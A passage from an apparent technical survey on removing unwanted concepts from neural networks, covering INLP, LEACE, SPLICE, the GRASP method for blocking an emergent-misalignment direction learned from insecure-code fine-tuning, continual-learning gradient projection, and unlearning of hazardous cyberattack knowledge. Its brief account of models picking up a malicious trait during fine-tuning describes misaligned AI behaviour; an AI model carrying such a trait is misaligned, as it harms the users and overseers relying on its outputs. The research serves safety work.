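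One probe rarely captures everything a linear reader could use. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, so that its weights no longer respond to them.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
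4. Repeat until no classifier predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common label.

Each classifier's weights are perpendicular to those of the earlier classifiers, so each round removes one dimension if the concept has two values. The collected weight vectors span the nuisance subspace.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, which they labelled male- or female-biased by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier initially predicted these labels with perfect accuracy. Removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs, such as "mother" and "father", reduced its accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds accuracy was 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still recovered the label 85% of the time.

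They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry gender. But the number of rounds INLP needs can depend on how badly the probe directions fit, as well as on how many dimensions the concept occupies. In the correlated-noise example, the concept varies along one direction, but the first round removes (1, −1) and leaves half the signal. The second round removes (1, 1), and nothing is left. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this explanation. In the same kind of gender experiment, a single projection along the difference of means prevented linear prediction about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less.

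INLP has a second problem when the concept correlates with the task. Even if the first round removes the background exactly, the kind of bird still predicts the background in 95% of the training images. The next classifier therefore uses the features that identify the bird, and INLP removes those too. Ravfogel and colleagues partly address this with a refinement that trains each classifier on examples from a single class of the main task, such as waterbirds, because the kind of bird can't predict the background within one class.

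### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It proves that a linear reader can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are enough because, for any convex loss, a linear reader's average loss over the examples with a given concept value is at least its loss at their average activation. If that average is the same for every value, always making the guess the reader makes there would do at least as well.

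Any projection that sends d to zero therefore makes a two-valued concept linearly unreadable. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average, in three steps. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations. It then removes the whitened difference of means by orthogonal projection, and finally it undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, multiplying out these steps gives

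r(h) = h − d · wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀd, with w = Σ⁻¹d

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The probe direction w determines how much to subtract, and the difference of means d determines what to subtract. The result is an *oblique* projection, which generally moves points at a slant instead of perpendicular to the plane where they land.

The table applies each method to the correlated-noise example.

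| Method | Activations afterwards | Accuracy of the best linear reader | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s + n, n) | 100% | 0 |
| Project out the probe direction | (s/2 + n, s/2 + n) | 69% | 0.5 |
| Project out the difference of means | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

The formula removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. *LEACE* compared the methods on removing information about 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT. The formula removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, after which a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

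Gradient projection needs the difference of means, d, but not the whitening used in LEACE. Projecting out d and applying LEACE both send d to zero and differ only in how they move other vectors. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either projection. Both projections move each point only along d, and a classifier whose weights are perpendicular to d gives the same score before and after the move. Gradient projection likewise keeps a layer's weight changes perpendicular to d.

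LEACE has the same weakness as the difference of means. With the 95% correlation, it also leaves the bird feature minus 0.9 times the background feature. A concept that no linear classifier can detect across the whole dataset may still be detectable within one class, such as waterbirds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore requires that no linear classifier can detect the concept within any class of the task.

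### When the spurious and core directions overlap

In real networks, the background and bird directions may not be perpendicular. Suppose the bird changes activations along (0, 1) and the background changes them along (0.8, 0.6). An orthogonal projection that removes the background direction turns the bird direction into (−0.48, 0.64). This vector has 36% less squared length and points in a different direction, which matters if later layers depend on the original one.

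Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE for this situation. It imposes two conditions on the projection P:

PΣ_hz = 0 and PΣ_hy = Σ_hy

Here Σ_hz is the covariance between the activations and the concept, and Σ_hy is the covariance between the activations and the task label. The first condition removes the concept, and the second keeps the activations' linear relation to the label unchanged. Among the projections that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least. If the covariances point along the two directions in the example, this projection maps (h₁, h₂) to (0, h₂ − 0.75h₁), which sends (0.8, 0.6) to zero and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

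The method fails if the two directions coincide, and it becomes more sensitive to noise as they get closer. For example, if the background direction were (0.1, 0.995), the second coordinate would become h₂ − 9.95h₁, which multiplies any noise in the first unit by about ten.

SPLICE is most useful when the rest of the network stays fixed, or when regularisation makes the size of the weights matter. It removes the same direction as LEACE, so by the refitting theorem, using it instead of LEACE makes no difference to an unregularised linear classifier trained afterwards. It also doesn't correct the tilt from correlated labels. Estimating both covariances on the 95% data again leaves the coordinate equal to the bird minus 0.9 times the background. SPLICE's second condition adds little to gradient projection, because gradient projection retrains the weights.

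Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) estimate the spurious direction differently in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. They fit two classifiers at once, one for the background and one for the bird, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular. An inner loop projects out the bird direction and refits both classifiers until it finds no further bird direction. They then add the background vector from the last fit to the spurious subspace. An outer loop projects that vector out and starts again.

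A statistical test decides whether to keep each direction. A direction counts as spurious only if it predicts the background better than chance and better than it predicts the bird. INLP checks only the first condition. The second stops the procedure from removing information about the bird merely because birds and backgrounds are correlated.

Holstege and colleagues checked this on 20-dimensional artificial data for which they knew both true directions. When the two features had a correlation of 0.8, joint estimation found a single spurious direction, while INLP went on to remove the core feature. Activations treated with LEACE still contained information about the spurious feature once the correlation was broken. We would expect this from the 95% example, because what remains there is partly the background in reverse.

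The perpendicularity requirement is an assumption about the network, and the artificial data were built to satisfy it. On sentence pairs processed by BERT, joint estimation did no better than LEACE when the test data lacked the correlation. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap. Joint estimation did better in a second test, where they trained BERT only on pairs without the spurious feature, a double exclamation mark, so removing that feature should not have affected the model's answers. Joint estimation left the model's accuracy intact, while INLP and LEACE removed some of the core feature. Joint estimation also needs some training examples in which the two labels differ, so it cannot help when the correlation is perfect.

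### Finding a direction without labels

Before researchers discovered emergent misalignment, nobody would have known to label it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore look for the unwanted trait in the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. They first fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way. For each matrix that LoRA modifies, they decompose the total change ΔW by singular value decomposition:

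ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term in the singular value decomposition links one input direction v to one output direction u. The singular value σ gives the strength of that link, and the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. GRASP keeps the first pair, u₁ and v₁, for each matrix and discards the fine-tuned model. It then trains again from the original model, using the pair in its rank-one projection.

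Nothing in this procedure checks that u₁v₁ᵀ carries the unwanted trait. The argument that it does treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of one gradient per training example, and splits each gradient into a part for the trait and a part for the task. It then makes three assumptions:

- **The trait is coherent.** Its part of every gradient is a positive multiple of the same matrix, u_S v_Sᵀ, with average strength α.
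- **The task is complex.** Its part has an average μ, spread about evenly over r perpendicular terms like those above, plus independent noise of typical size at most τ. Insecure code, for example, includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords.
- **The trait is surprising.** Its strength α is much larger than ‖μ‖, the overall size of the task's average gradient, and much larger than τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

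Theorem 1 then bounds how closely the estimated directions match the true ones:

|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(α√r) − O(τ/(α√N))

A product of 1 means both directions are exactly right. The first error term comes from the task's consistent push on the weights. It shrinks if the trait is stronger or the task is spread over more directions, but more data does not reduce it. The second error term comes from variation between examples and shrinks as N grows.

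The proof compares a lower and an upper bound on the largest singular value, σ₁. σ₁ is at least u_SᵀΔWv_S, so it is at least Nα minus the most that the task and noise can subtract. It is also at most Nα times the product of alignments, plus the most that the task and noise can add. Combining the bounds and dividing by Nα gives the theorem. If the trait is twice as strong as the task's average gradient and there is no noise, the product is at least 0.9 for a task spread over 100 directions and at least 0.5 for one spread over four. The theorem gives no guarantee for a task with only one direction, because the bound is then zero.

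### What if the task is the largest coherent direction?

The decomposition ranks directions only by size, so it doesn't distinguish directions that come from the trait from those that come from the task. If the task contributes one consistent change that is larger than the trait's and perpendicular to it, GRASP blocks the task's change and leaves the trait's unblocked. If the two changes overlap, GRASP blocks a mixture of them.

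This can fail badly, as in the two-feature regression from the previous section. Ordinary training from zero ended at weights of (0.6, 0.4) for the core and spurious features. With a single output, the top singular direction is that weight vector scaled to length one, so GRASP would block it and train again along the perpendicular direction. The new weights would be (−0.14, 0.21). The core feature's weight would have the wrong sign, and the spurious feature's weight would still be about half its former size. The layer's error would be 0.96 in training and 1.29 once the correlation breaks, compared with 1 for always guessing zero.

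This case violates the second assumption because the task is a single direction. A two-class bird classifier nearly violates it too, because in its last layer every example pushes along the same output direction, the difference between the two class scores. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that their theorem gives no guarantee when the assumptions fail, and consider this appropriate. But the algorithm still returns a direction and blocks it. The researchers recommend inspecting the singular vectors and judging whether these represent something worth removing, which brings back some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

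They support the third assumption by arguing that an unexpected trait produces large gradients. A pretrained model assigns low probability to every coding answer coming from someone hiding malicious intent, but it already has some ability at the task. In their insecure-code experiment, the base model wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of test completions before fine-tuning. They also cite the educational control, but it does not measure whether the trait or the task contributes more to ΔW.

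### The measured spectra and the choice of rank

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues examined the singular values of the unprotected fine-tunes in two experiments, one on bad medical advice and one on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts.

| Training data | Share of squared size in the first term | Average σ₁/σ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | 63.4% | 2.8 |

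After the first value, the spectrum falls smoothly, with each singular value 1.1 to 1.4 times the next. This fits one coherent trait on top of a varied task, but it equally fits a task with one dominant component and several weaker ones. Running the same decomposition on the educational version of the insecure-code data would help distinguish these explanations, because a similar gap there could not come from the malicious trait.

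The gap is also too small for Theorem 1 to guarantee a close alignment. Let ε be the largest singular value of the non-trait part of the matrix, divided by the singular value of the trait part. Standard bounds on singular values give σ₂/σ₁ ≤ ε/(1 − ε), so a matrix with the average σ₁/σ₂ of 2.3 must have ε of at least 0.30. The alignment guaranteed by the theorem is at most 1 − 2ε, so here it is no higher than about 0.39. Even for the best layer in the medical experiment, where σ₁/σ₂ is 7, the guarantee is at most 0.75. These are worst-case bounds, so the true alignment may be much higher, but the evidence for that has to come from how the model's behaviour changes when GRASP blocks the direction.

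If the trait occupies several dimensions, the same method can keep the first k singular vectors on each side. To choose k, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compute the gap between successive singular values on a logarithmic scale:

G_j = log σ_j − log σ_(j+1)

The paper sets k to the j with the largest gap, up to a modest limit. At the average ratio for medical advice, the first gap is 0.83 and later gaps range from about 0.1 to 0.34, so k = 1. The paper advises trusting a gap only if it recurs across many matrices, random splits of the data or nearby checkpoints, and not applying the theorem when there is no clear gap. For larger k, the theorem requires even the trait's weakest direction to stand out from the task and the noise. It then recovers the subspace, but not which direction within it represents which aspect of the trait.

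### A large gradient need not carry what is learned

GRASP's third assumption links importance to size, but research on optimisation gives a reason to be careful about that link. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that during training the gradient becomes concentrated in a few directions, about as many as there are classes. These are the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature, and they form the *dominant subspace*. The paper suggested that learning may happen mostly inside it.

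Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested that suggestion by projecting the updates. When they kept only the part in the dominant subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part, which made up most of each update, training worked as well as before. They saw similar results with momentum and with adaptive optimisers. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. Removing the dominant part made training slightly faster in some runs. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the dominant part of the update barely changed how fast training converged, while rescaling the rest changed it much more.

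These results make intuitive sense if the loss is pictured as a steep valley. The gradient points mostly across the valley, and each step overshoots to the other side, so successive steps largely cancel. The small component along the valley floor keeps the same sign, so it accumulates.

Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2026), in *DOME*, turned this into a training method. For each batch, they subtract the average gradient from the individual examples' gradients, track the directions in which the differences vary most, and project those directions out of the gradient before the optimiser step. They also call these directions a nuisance subspace, but theirs carries noise rather than a spurious feature. They trained an image classifier with about 78,000 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed 100 directions. This removed most of the gradient's norm, but the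 loss was slightly lower and the accuracy slightly higher than without the projection.

The share of a gradient that a projection removes is therefore a poor measure of how much learning it prevents. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found that concept subspaces contain more of the gradient than control subspaces do, but removing this larger share may still have little effect on what the network learns.

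This problem affects GRASP less than it would affect a method that picked out the largest component of each individual gradient, because GRASP decomposes the total weight change, in which steps that alternate in sign have mostly cancelled. DOME instead subtracts the average and looks for fluctuations around it. In GRASP, however, a large net change along u₁v₁ᵀ shows only that the first fine-tune moved the weights in that direction. Testing whether a second fine-tune needs that direction to learn the trait requires retraining with the direction blocked.

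## What does the method take from continual learning?

Much of the work on gradient projection comes from continual learning, where a network has to learn a series of tasks without access to the data from earlier ones. In ordinary training, each gradient depends only on the current batch, so training on a new task also changes weights that the old tasks need. The resulting collapse in accuracy on the old tasks, called *catastrophic forgetting*, can happen even when the network is large enough to learn all the tasks together.

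Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using image features from a fixed, pretrained network. The classifier reached 78.31% accuracy when it learned all the classes together, but only 4.27% when it learned them one after another with stochastic gradient descent. With a projection that protected what it had learned about earlier classes, sequential training reached 75.24%.

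### Protecting old inputs or old outputs

Zeng and colleagues called their method orthogonal weight modification. It is a softened right projection, which multiplies each weight change by

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

where the columns of A are all the inputs the layer has received so far and α is a small constant. If the old inputs have singular value s along some direction, P keeps a fraction α/(s² + α) of the change along it. That is nearly zero for directions the old inputs use heavily and one for directions they never use. The method updates P after each batch, so it doesn't have to store the old inputs.

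A year later, *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that protects the network's outputs directly. After each task, the method stores the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to all the weights, for a sample of training examples. It then removes from every later gradient the component that lies in the span of the stored gradients. This is the earlier general formula for a constrained update, with one row of J for each stored gradient. The method uses gradients of the score because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples the network already fits, and so carries little information about what to protect.

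"Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning" tests the method on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After training on the fifth version, plain gradient descent classified 60.6% of the first version's test images correctly, and orthogonal gradient descent classified 79.5% correctly. A-GEM, another method, which stores old examples, scored 85.5%.

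The stored gradients are exact only at the weights where the method computed them. They become less accurate as training changes the weights, so the method needs small steps. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that the method resists forgetting in an idealised regime where these gradients stay constant during training, but also finds that changes in the gradients matter in practice. Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory. Even the small digit network has about 90,000 weights, so 200 stored gradients per task come to 18 million numbers.

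### Gradient projection memory

Saha and colleagues avoided most of that storage. Since every row of a layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, it is enough to store the main directions of those inputs. Their method, gradient projection memory or GPM, works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Pass a random sample of its training examples through the trained network. For each layer, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
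3. Decompose R by singular value decomposition, R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Here the u vectors are directions in the layer's *input* space, and σᵢ² is the part of the inputs' total squared length that lies along uᵢ.
4. Keep the first k directions, for the smallest k that satisfies σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ ε(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The threshold ε is usually between 0.95 and 1.
5. Store these directions as the columns of a matrix M. While training on the next task, replace every gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.
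6. After that task, collect its inputs R₂ and subtract the part that M already covers, leaving R₂ − MMᵀR₂. Decompose the remainder and add its leading directions to M until M covers a share ε of R₂. Then go on to the next task.

Suppose the squared singular values for the first task are 80, 15, 4 and 1, and ε is 0.97. The first two directions cover 95% and the third brings this to 99%, so the method keeps three and leaves one free. If these three cover 90% of the second task's inputs, new directions need to cover only another 7%. Related tasks therefore use less space than unrelated ones.

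In 2021, Wang and colleagues published a closely related method, Adam-NSCL. For each layer, it keeps a running average of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the layer's inputs. It then projects Adam's updates onto the directions in which this average has its smallest singular values. *Rethinking Gradient Projection Continual Learning* proves that projecting onto the null space is equivalent to subtracting the component in the input space. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions and in whether they project the gradient before the optimiser step or the update after it.

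### Where the guarantee weakens

If M covered every old input exactly, the earlier layer-by-layer argument would apply and the outputs on old tasks would not change. Real implementations fall short of this for several reasons.

The projection protects only the part of an old input x that lies inside M, so the layer's response to the remainder can still change. With the threshold ε at 0.97, the remainder can hold 3% of the inputs' squared length, which is about 17% of their typical length. Saha and colleagues found that raising ε reduced these changes and the forgetting that came with them.

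The method also estimates the directions from a sample, such as 125 of a task's 4,750 training images, and other images may have components outside them. Errors then build up with depth, because once an early layer responds slightly differently, later layers receive inputs that differ from the ones M was built to cover. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which uses the same projection for unlearning, notes that its stored activations go out of date in this way.

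The projection does not cover some trained parameters, such as those that normalisation layers use to rescale activations. Saha and colleagues fixed these parameters after the first task, while Wang and colleagues penalised changes to them.

Wang and colleagues also had to relax the null space, because the matrices they measured had no singular values of exactly zero. They counted a direction as part of the null space if its singular value was at most *a* times the smallest one. A larger *a* gives the network more room to learn new tasks (more *plasticity*) but protects old tasks less (less *stability*). When they raised *a* from 10 to 50 on a sequence of ten image tasks, average accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the average accuracy lost on earlier tasks grew from 1.6 to 3.0 points. On a harder sequence of 25 tasks, the same change lowered average accuracy from 58.3% to 57.1% and increased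 the loss on earlier tasks from 6.1 to 11.6 points.

### A benchmark result

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes each. A five-layer convolutional network learned the tasks in order, without seeing images from earlier tasks again. The table shows the network's average accuracy on all ten tasks after training, and how much accuracy it had lost on earlier tasks since learning them.

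| Method | How it protects old tasks | Average accuracy | Points lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | projects out the main directions of old inputs | 72.5% | under 1 |
| HAT | learns masks that protect important units | 72.1% | under 1 |
| EWC | penalises changes to important weights | 68.8% | 2 |
| A-GEM | stores old examples and removes conflicting gradients | 64.0% | 15 |
| Orthogonal weight modification | projects out all old inputs, softened by α | 50.9% | 30 |
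| Training on all tasks together | not needed | 79.6% | – |

GPM forgot almost nothing but finished 7 points below joint training, so the gap must come from how well the network learned each task in the first place. The poor result for orthogonal weight modification contrasts sharply with its success on ImageNet, where only the classifier was trained and the features were fixed.

This benchmark is also fairly easy, because each task has its own output layer, which the projection leaves unconstrained, and the network is given the task each test image belongs to. In a harder test, Saha and colleagues trained a network on the ten handwritten digits one at a time and tested it without identifying the task. GPM reached 70.7% accuracy and lost 26 points on earlier digits, while a method that generates and replays old data reached 81.8%.

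### The free space runs out

Each task adds directions to M, and a layer has only as many directions as inputs. In one of Saha and colleagues' runs on ten shuffled-digit tasks, the network's middle layer had 100 inputs. The first six tasks added 60, 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1 directions, using all 100. After that, the layer's projected gradient was zero, so its weights could no longer change. In another experiment, five unrelated image datasets used up 78% of the gradient space.

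The projection can even block a new task entirely. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give the example of a second task that keeps the first task's images and labels but reverses the sign of every input. The inputs span the same subspace as before, so the projection removes the whole gradient and the network learns nothing, although reversing the sign of the weights would solve the task.

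Trust region gradient projection reuses the frozen weights. For each layer, it selects old tasks whose subspace contains a large part of the new task's gradient. If B is a basis for such a subspace, the old weights act on it through WBBᵀ. The method replaces this with WBQBᵀ, where Q is a small matrix that it trains for the new task alone. In the example with reversed signs, Q = −I gives the right answer. W stays the same within the subspace, so the old task is unaffected. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the method's average accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for GPM.

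Other variants loosen the constraint instead. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) describes scaled gradient projection as allowing smaller steps along protected directions. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) looks for a null space that old and new tasks share. Its method scored between 0.7 and 2.2 points higher than Adam-NSCL on three benchmarks, but it also trained the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, so the shared null space may not account for the whole gain.

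*Rethinking Gradient Projection Continual Learning* separates directions shared by several tasks from those specific to one, and constrains the two groups to different degrees. Its measurements on CIFAR-100 suggest this could help because most of the space lost to projection goes to task-specific directions. Between the second and tenth tasks, that group grew from an average of 152 to 498 dimensions per layer, while the shared group grew from 7 to 67.

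### Recent uses

Researchers now apply these methods to large pretrained models, where the "old task" is everything the model could already do. In *Unified Gradient Projection*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) taught OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper five languages, including Malay and Māori, while trying to preserve its accuracy in Thai, Vietnamese, English and French. At each step they computed a reference gradient from stored recordings, drawn equally from the old languages. They changed the new gradient only when it pointed against the reference, by removing the conflicting component. They also mixed old recordings into the training data.

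On the largest model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the word error rate in the old languages from 6.7% to 15.6%. Combining projection with replayed recordings kept it at 6.7% and lowered the error rate in the new languages from 26.8% to 12.9%. Forgetting was 4.2 points with projection alone and 4.1 points with replay alone, compared with 0.04 points for the combination. On the medium-sized model, replay alone preserved the old languages slightly better than the combination did.

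*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) does something similar without keeping old data during training. It trains PaliGemma2-3B, a model that answers questions about images, to control a robot arm. Before training, the method records the mean and variance of each layer's activations on 3,000 visual questions. During training, it computes the gradient of a penalty for drifting from these values, and removes any component of the robot task's gradient that would increase the penalty.

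Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the model's loss on held-out visual questions within 300 steps. With the projection, accuracy on a standard test of such questions stayed at 60.2%, the same as before training, and the model learned the robot actions just as quickly. The projection had this large effect even though it removed only 0.62% of the gradient's squared length. By contrast, earlier experiments showed that removing most of a gradient can leave learning almost unaffected.

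*Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the projection to Muon, an optimiser that gives every singular direction of an update the same size. It requires that UᵀΔWV = 0, where U and V each hold k directions taken from the pretrained model. For k = 1, this is GRASP's constraint. Projecting the gradient and then applying Muon would break the constraint. For example, suppose the projection has set the top-left entry of a 2-by-2 gradient to zero, leaving the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Muon turns these rows into (−0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.45), so the top-left entry is no longer zero.

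Lu and colleagues instead add a correction to the gradient *before* Muon processes it, and adjust the correction until the resulting update satisfies the constraint. One or two adjustments per step are usually enough. In their experiments on language models, this approach worked better than plain sequential fine-tuning and earlier orthogonal methods.

### Why freezing is less useful against a spurious feature

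In continual learning, the network already handles the old inputs correctly, so its responses to them should ideally stay the same. The response to a spurious feature, however, should be zero. The projection keeps that response at its current value, so it helps only if the network does not yet depend on the feature, as the two-feature example showed.

The training loss also works against the projection, which it usually doesn't do in continual learning. Forgetting an old task is a side effect of learning a new one and doesn't in itself lower the new task's loss, so a projection that blocks most of the interference gets most of the benefit. In Waterbirds, using the background does lower the loss, so training keeps pushing the network to use it in any way the projection doesn't block.

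The shuffled-digit experiment suggests how easily a network can find such a route. The middle layer could not change at all after the sixth task, but the network must still have learned the last four tasks. If it had only guessed on them, its average accuracy could not have exceeded 64%, and GPM averaged 93.9%. The layers on either side could still change enough to learn the new tasks. Continual learning needs this, but it suggests that blocking a spurious feature in one layer may achieve little if the other layers can still change.

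Trust region gradient projection shows that a network can also put frozen weights to new use without changing them. To see what this could mean for a spurious feature, add a trainable scale *a* to the two-feature example:

ŷ = a(w_c c + w_s s)

Suppose the projection freezes the spurious weight w_s at only 0.1. Training can still raise *a* to 4 and set the core weight w_c to 0.15. The effective weights are then 0.6 for the core feature and 0.4 for the spurious one, the same as without the projection. If w_s is exactly zero, no value of *a* can bring the spurious feature back. In a pretrained network, w_s will rarely start at exactly zero, which is another reason to clear the nuisance subspace from the weights before training.

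## How do unlearning and safety-preserving fine-tuning use the same projection?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Someone may ask a company to delete their photographs, or the company may discover that some of its labels were wrong. Retraining from scratch without the data would work but takes a lot of compute. Unlearning methods instead start from the trained network and take a limited number of steps that make it worse on the *forget set*, the data to be removed. These steps should not change its performance on the *retained* data. Continual learning has the same requirement, so gradient projection can help meet it here too.

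### Projected-gradient unlearning

Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted gradient projection memory to image classifiers:

1. After ordinary training, pass all the training data through the network. For each layer, collect the inputs as the columns of a matrix R, and store the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of RRᵀ.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute the same matrix for the forget set and subtract it: R_rR_rᵀ = RRᵀ − R_fR_fᵀ. This gives the matrix for the retained data, without access to that data.
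3. Keep its leading directions, up to 90% or 95% of the total of the singular values, as the columns of M.
4. Compute the gradient G of a *forget loss* on the forget set, and update the weights with G − GMMᵀ.
5. Stop when accuracy on the forget set has fallen to about the accuracy on images that the network never trained on.

For an image with label y, the forget loss is

L = −log(1 − p_y + ε) − λH(p)

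where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the label, H(p) is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, and ε is a small constant that limits the gradient when p_y is close to 1. The first term pushes the label's probability down, and the second spreads probability evenly over the classes. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the entropy, which contradicts the paper's description of it.)

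In unlearning, the protected subspace belongs to the data worth keeping. The forget loss removes the unwanted knowledge, and the projection only restricts the resulting updates to directions outside that subspace.

Hoang and colleagues used the method to remove the influence of 500 aeroplane photographs from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Afterwards the network misclassified 9.9% of those photographs, compared with 9.3% for a network retrained without them. The two networks had nearly the same error on the test set. Unlearning took 88 seconds and retraining took 1,021. Another method, which retrained only the last three layers, misclassified 0.1% of the photographs, so the earlier layers must have kept most of what the network had learned from them.

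Wrong labels were harder to unlearn. Hoang and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, and then tried to remove the effect of the swaps. A mislabelled cat activates much the same directions as a correctly labelled one, so a subspace that protects the good examples also blocks much of the correction. They therefore used trust region gradient projection, which can reuse protected directions, in the last layer. With half of the 50,000 training images mislabelled, this raised test accuracy from 45.4% to 83.1%, compared with 86.9% from training on the correctly labelled images alone. The same overlap would arise in unlearning a background while protecting the bird in front of it.

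### Making forget updates orthogonal to retained gradients

A more direct approach protects the retained loss instead of each layer's responses. The simplest way to forget is gradient ascent, which moves the weights by ηg_f, where g_f is the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set. To first order, this changes the retained loss by ηg_r·g_f, where g_r is the gradient of that loss. *UNO* (2025) points out that ascent can erase retained knowledge when the two gradients overlap. Subtracting g_f's component along g_r from the update makes the first-order change zero.

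An update can still change the loss on individual retained examples if the projection removes only their average gradient rather than each example's own. Suppose two retained examples have gradients (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the forget gradient is (0, 1, 1). The average retained gradient, (1, 0, 0), is already orthogonal to the forget gradient, so projecting it out changes nothing. Ascent along the forget gradient then raises the first example's loss and lowers the second's. Projecting out both examples' gradients leaves (0, 0, 1), which affects neither loss.

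Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, compared the two versions by making the speech recogniser Whisper-Tiny unable to transcribe one speaker. The original model got 11.1% of words wrong on other people's speech. After unlearning with LoRA, this rose to 41.2% with the average gradient and 16.4% with the separate gradients. Adding ordinary training on retained recordings lowered the latter to 14.0%, and the model got 98.5% of words wrong on new recordings of the forgotten speaker. When they removed whole classes from ImageNet classifiers, projection did slightly worse than a method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set.

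Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, apply the same idea to language models. At each step they project the forget gradient away from the gradients of a small retained batch, then add the retained gradient. They define orthogonality using the optimiser's scaling, which is meant to avoid the leak that Adam can cause. They prove that, to first order, a step cannot raise the loss on that batch, and the remaining error grows with the square of the step size.

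One of their tests uses questions about 200 fictitious authors, whom the model knows only from fine-tuning. When a 3-billion-parameter model had to forget 5% of the authors using a forget loss called SimNPO, the projection lowered its score for reproducing forgotten text from 0.25 to 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a model that had never seen the authors. The same score for retained authors, where higher is better, rose from 0.61 to 0.80. This was one of the best results. With another forget loss, NPO, the projection made retention slightly worse on the same task.

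The results on hazardous knowledge are less encouraging. On multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, the original model scored 44.5%. A forget loss called WGA reduced this to 24.6%, about the level of guessing, but also reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 25.5%. With Zhou and colleagues' projection, the model kept most of its general knowledge, scoring 55.0% on MMLU, but it also kept much of its hazardous knowledge, scoring 38.2% on the cyberattack questions.

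*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* protects a different subspace, the one that earlier forget sets occupied. Once a forget loss has removed something, the projection stops later updates from restoring it or damaging the model further along the same directions. After five rounds of gradient ascent on a small model, a measure of general usefulness fell from 0.60 to 0.16 without the projection and to 0.46 with it. Part of that gain came from forgetting less, since the model trained with the projection still reproduced 63% of the tokens it was meant to forget, compared with 30% for the model trained without it. With negative preference optimization (NPO) instead of gradient ascent, the projection improved both usefulness and forgetting.

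### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the network learn the unwanted capability but tries to confine it to a part that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. If the mask applies to the weights and contains only zeros and ones, this projects the gradients onto a chosen set of weights. Text about viruses, for instance, might update only a few dozen designated neurons. Developers don't have to find a nuisance subspace, because they decide in advance where the capability should go.

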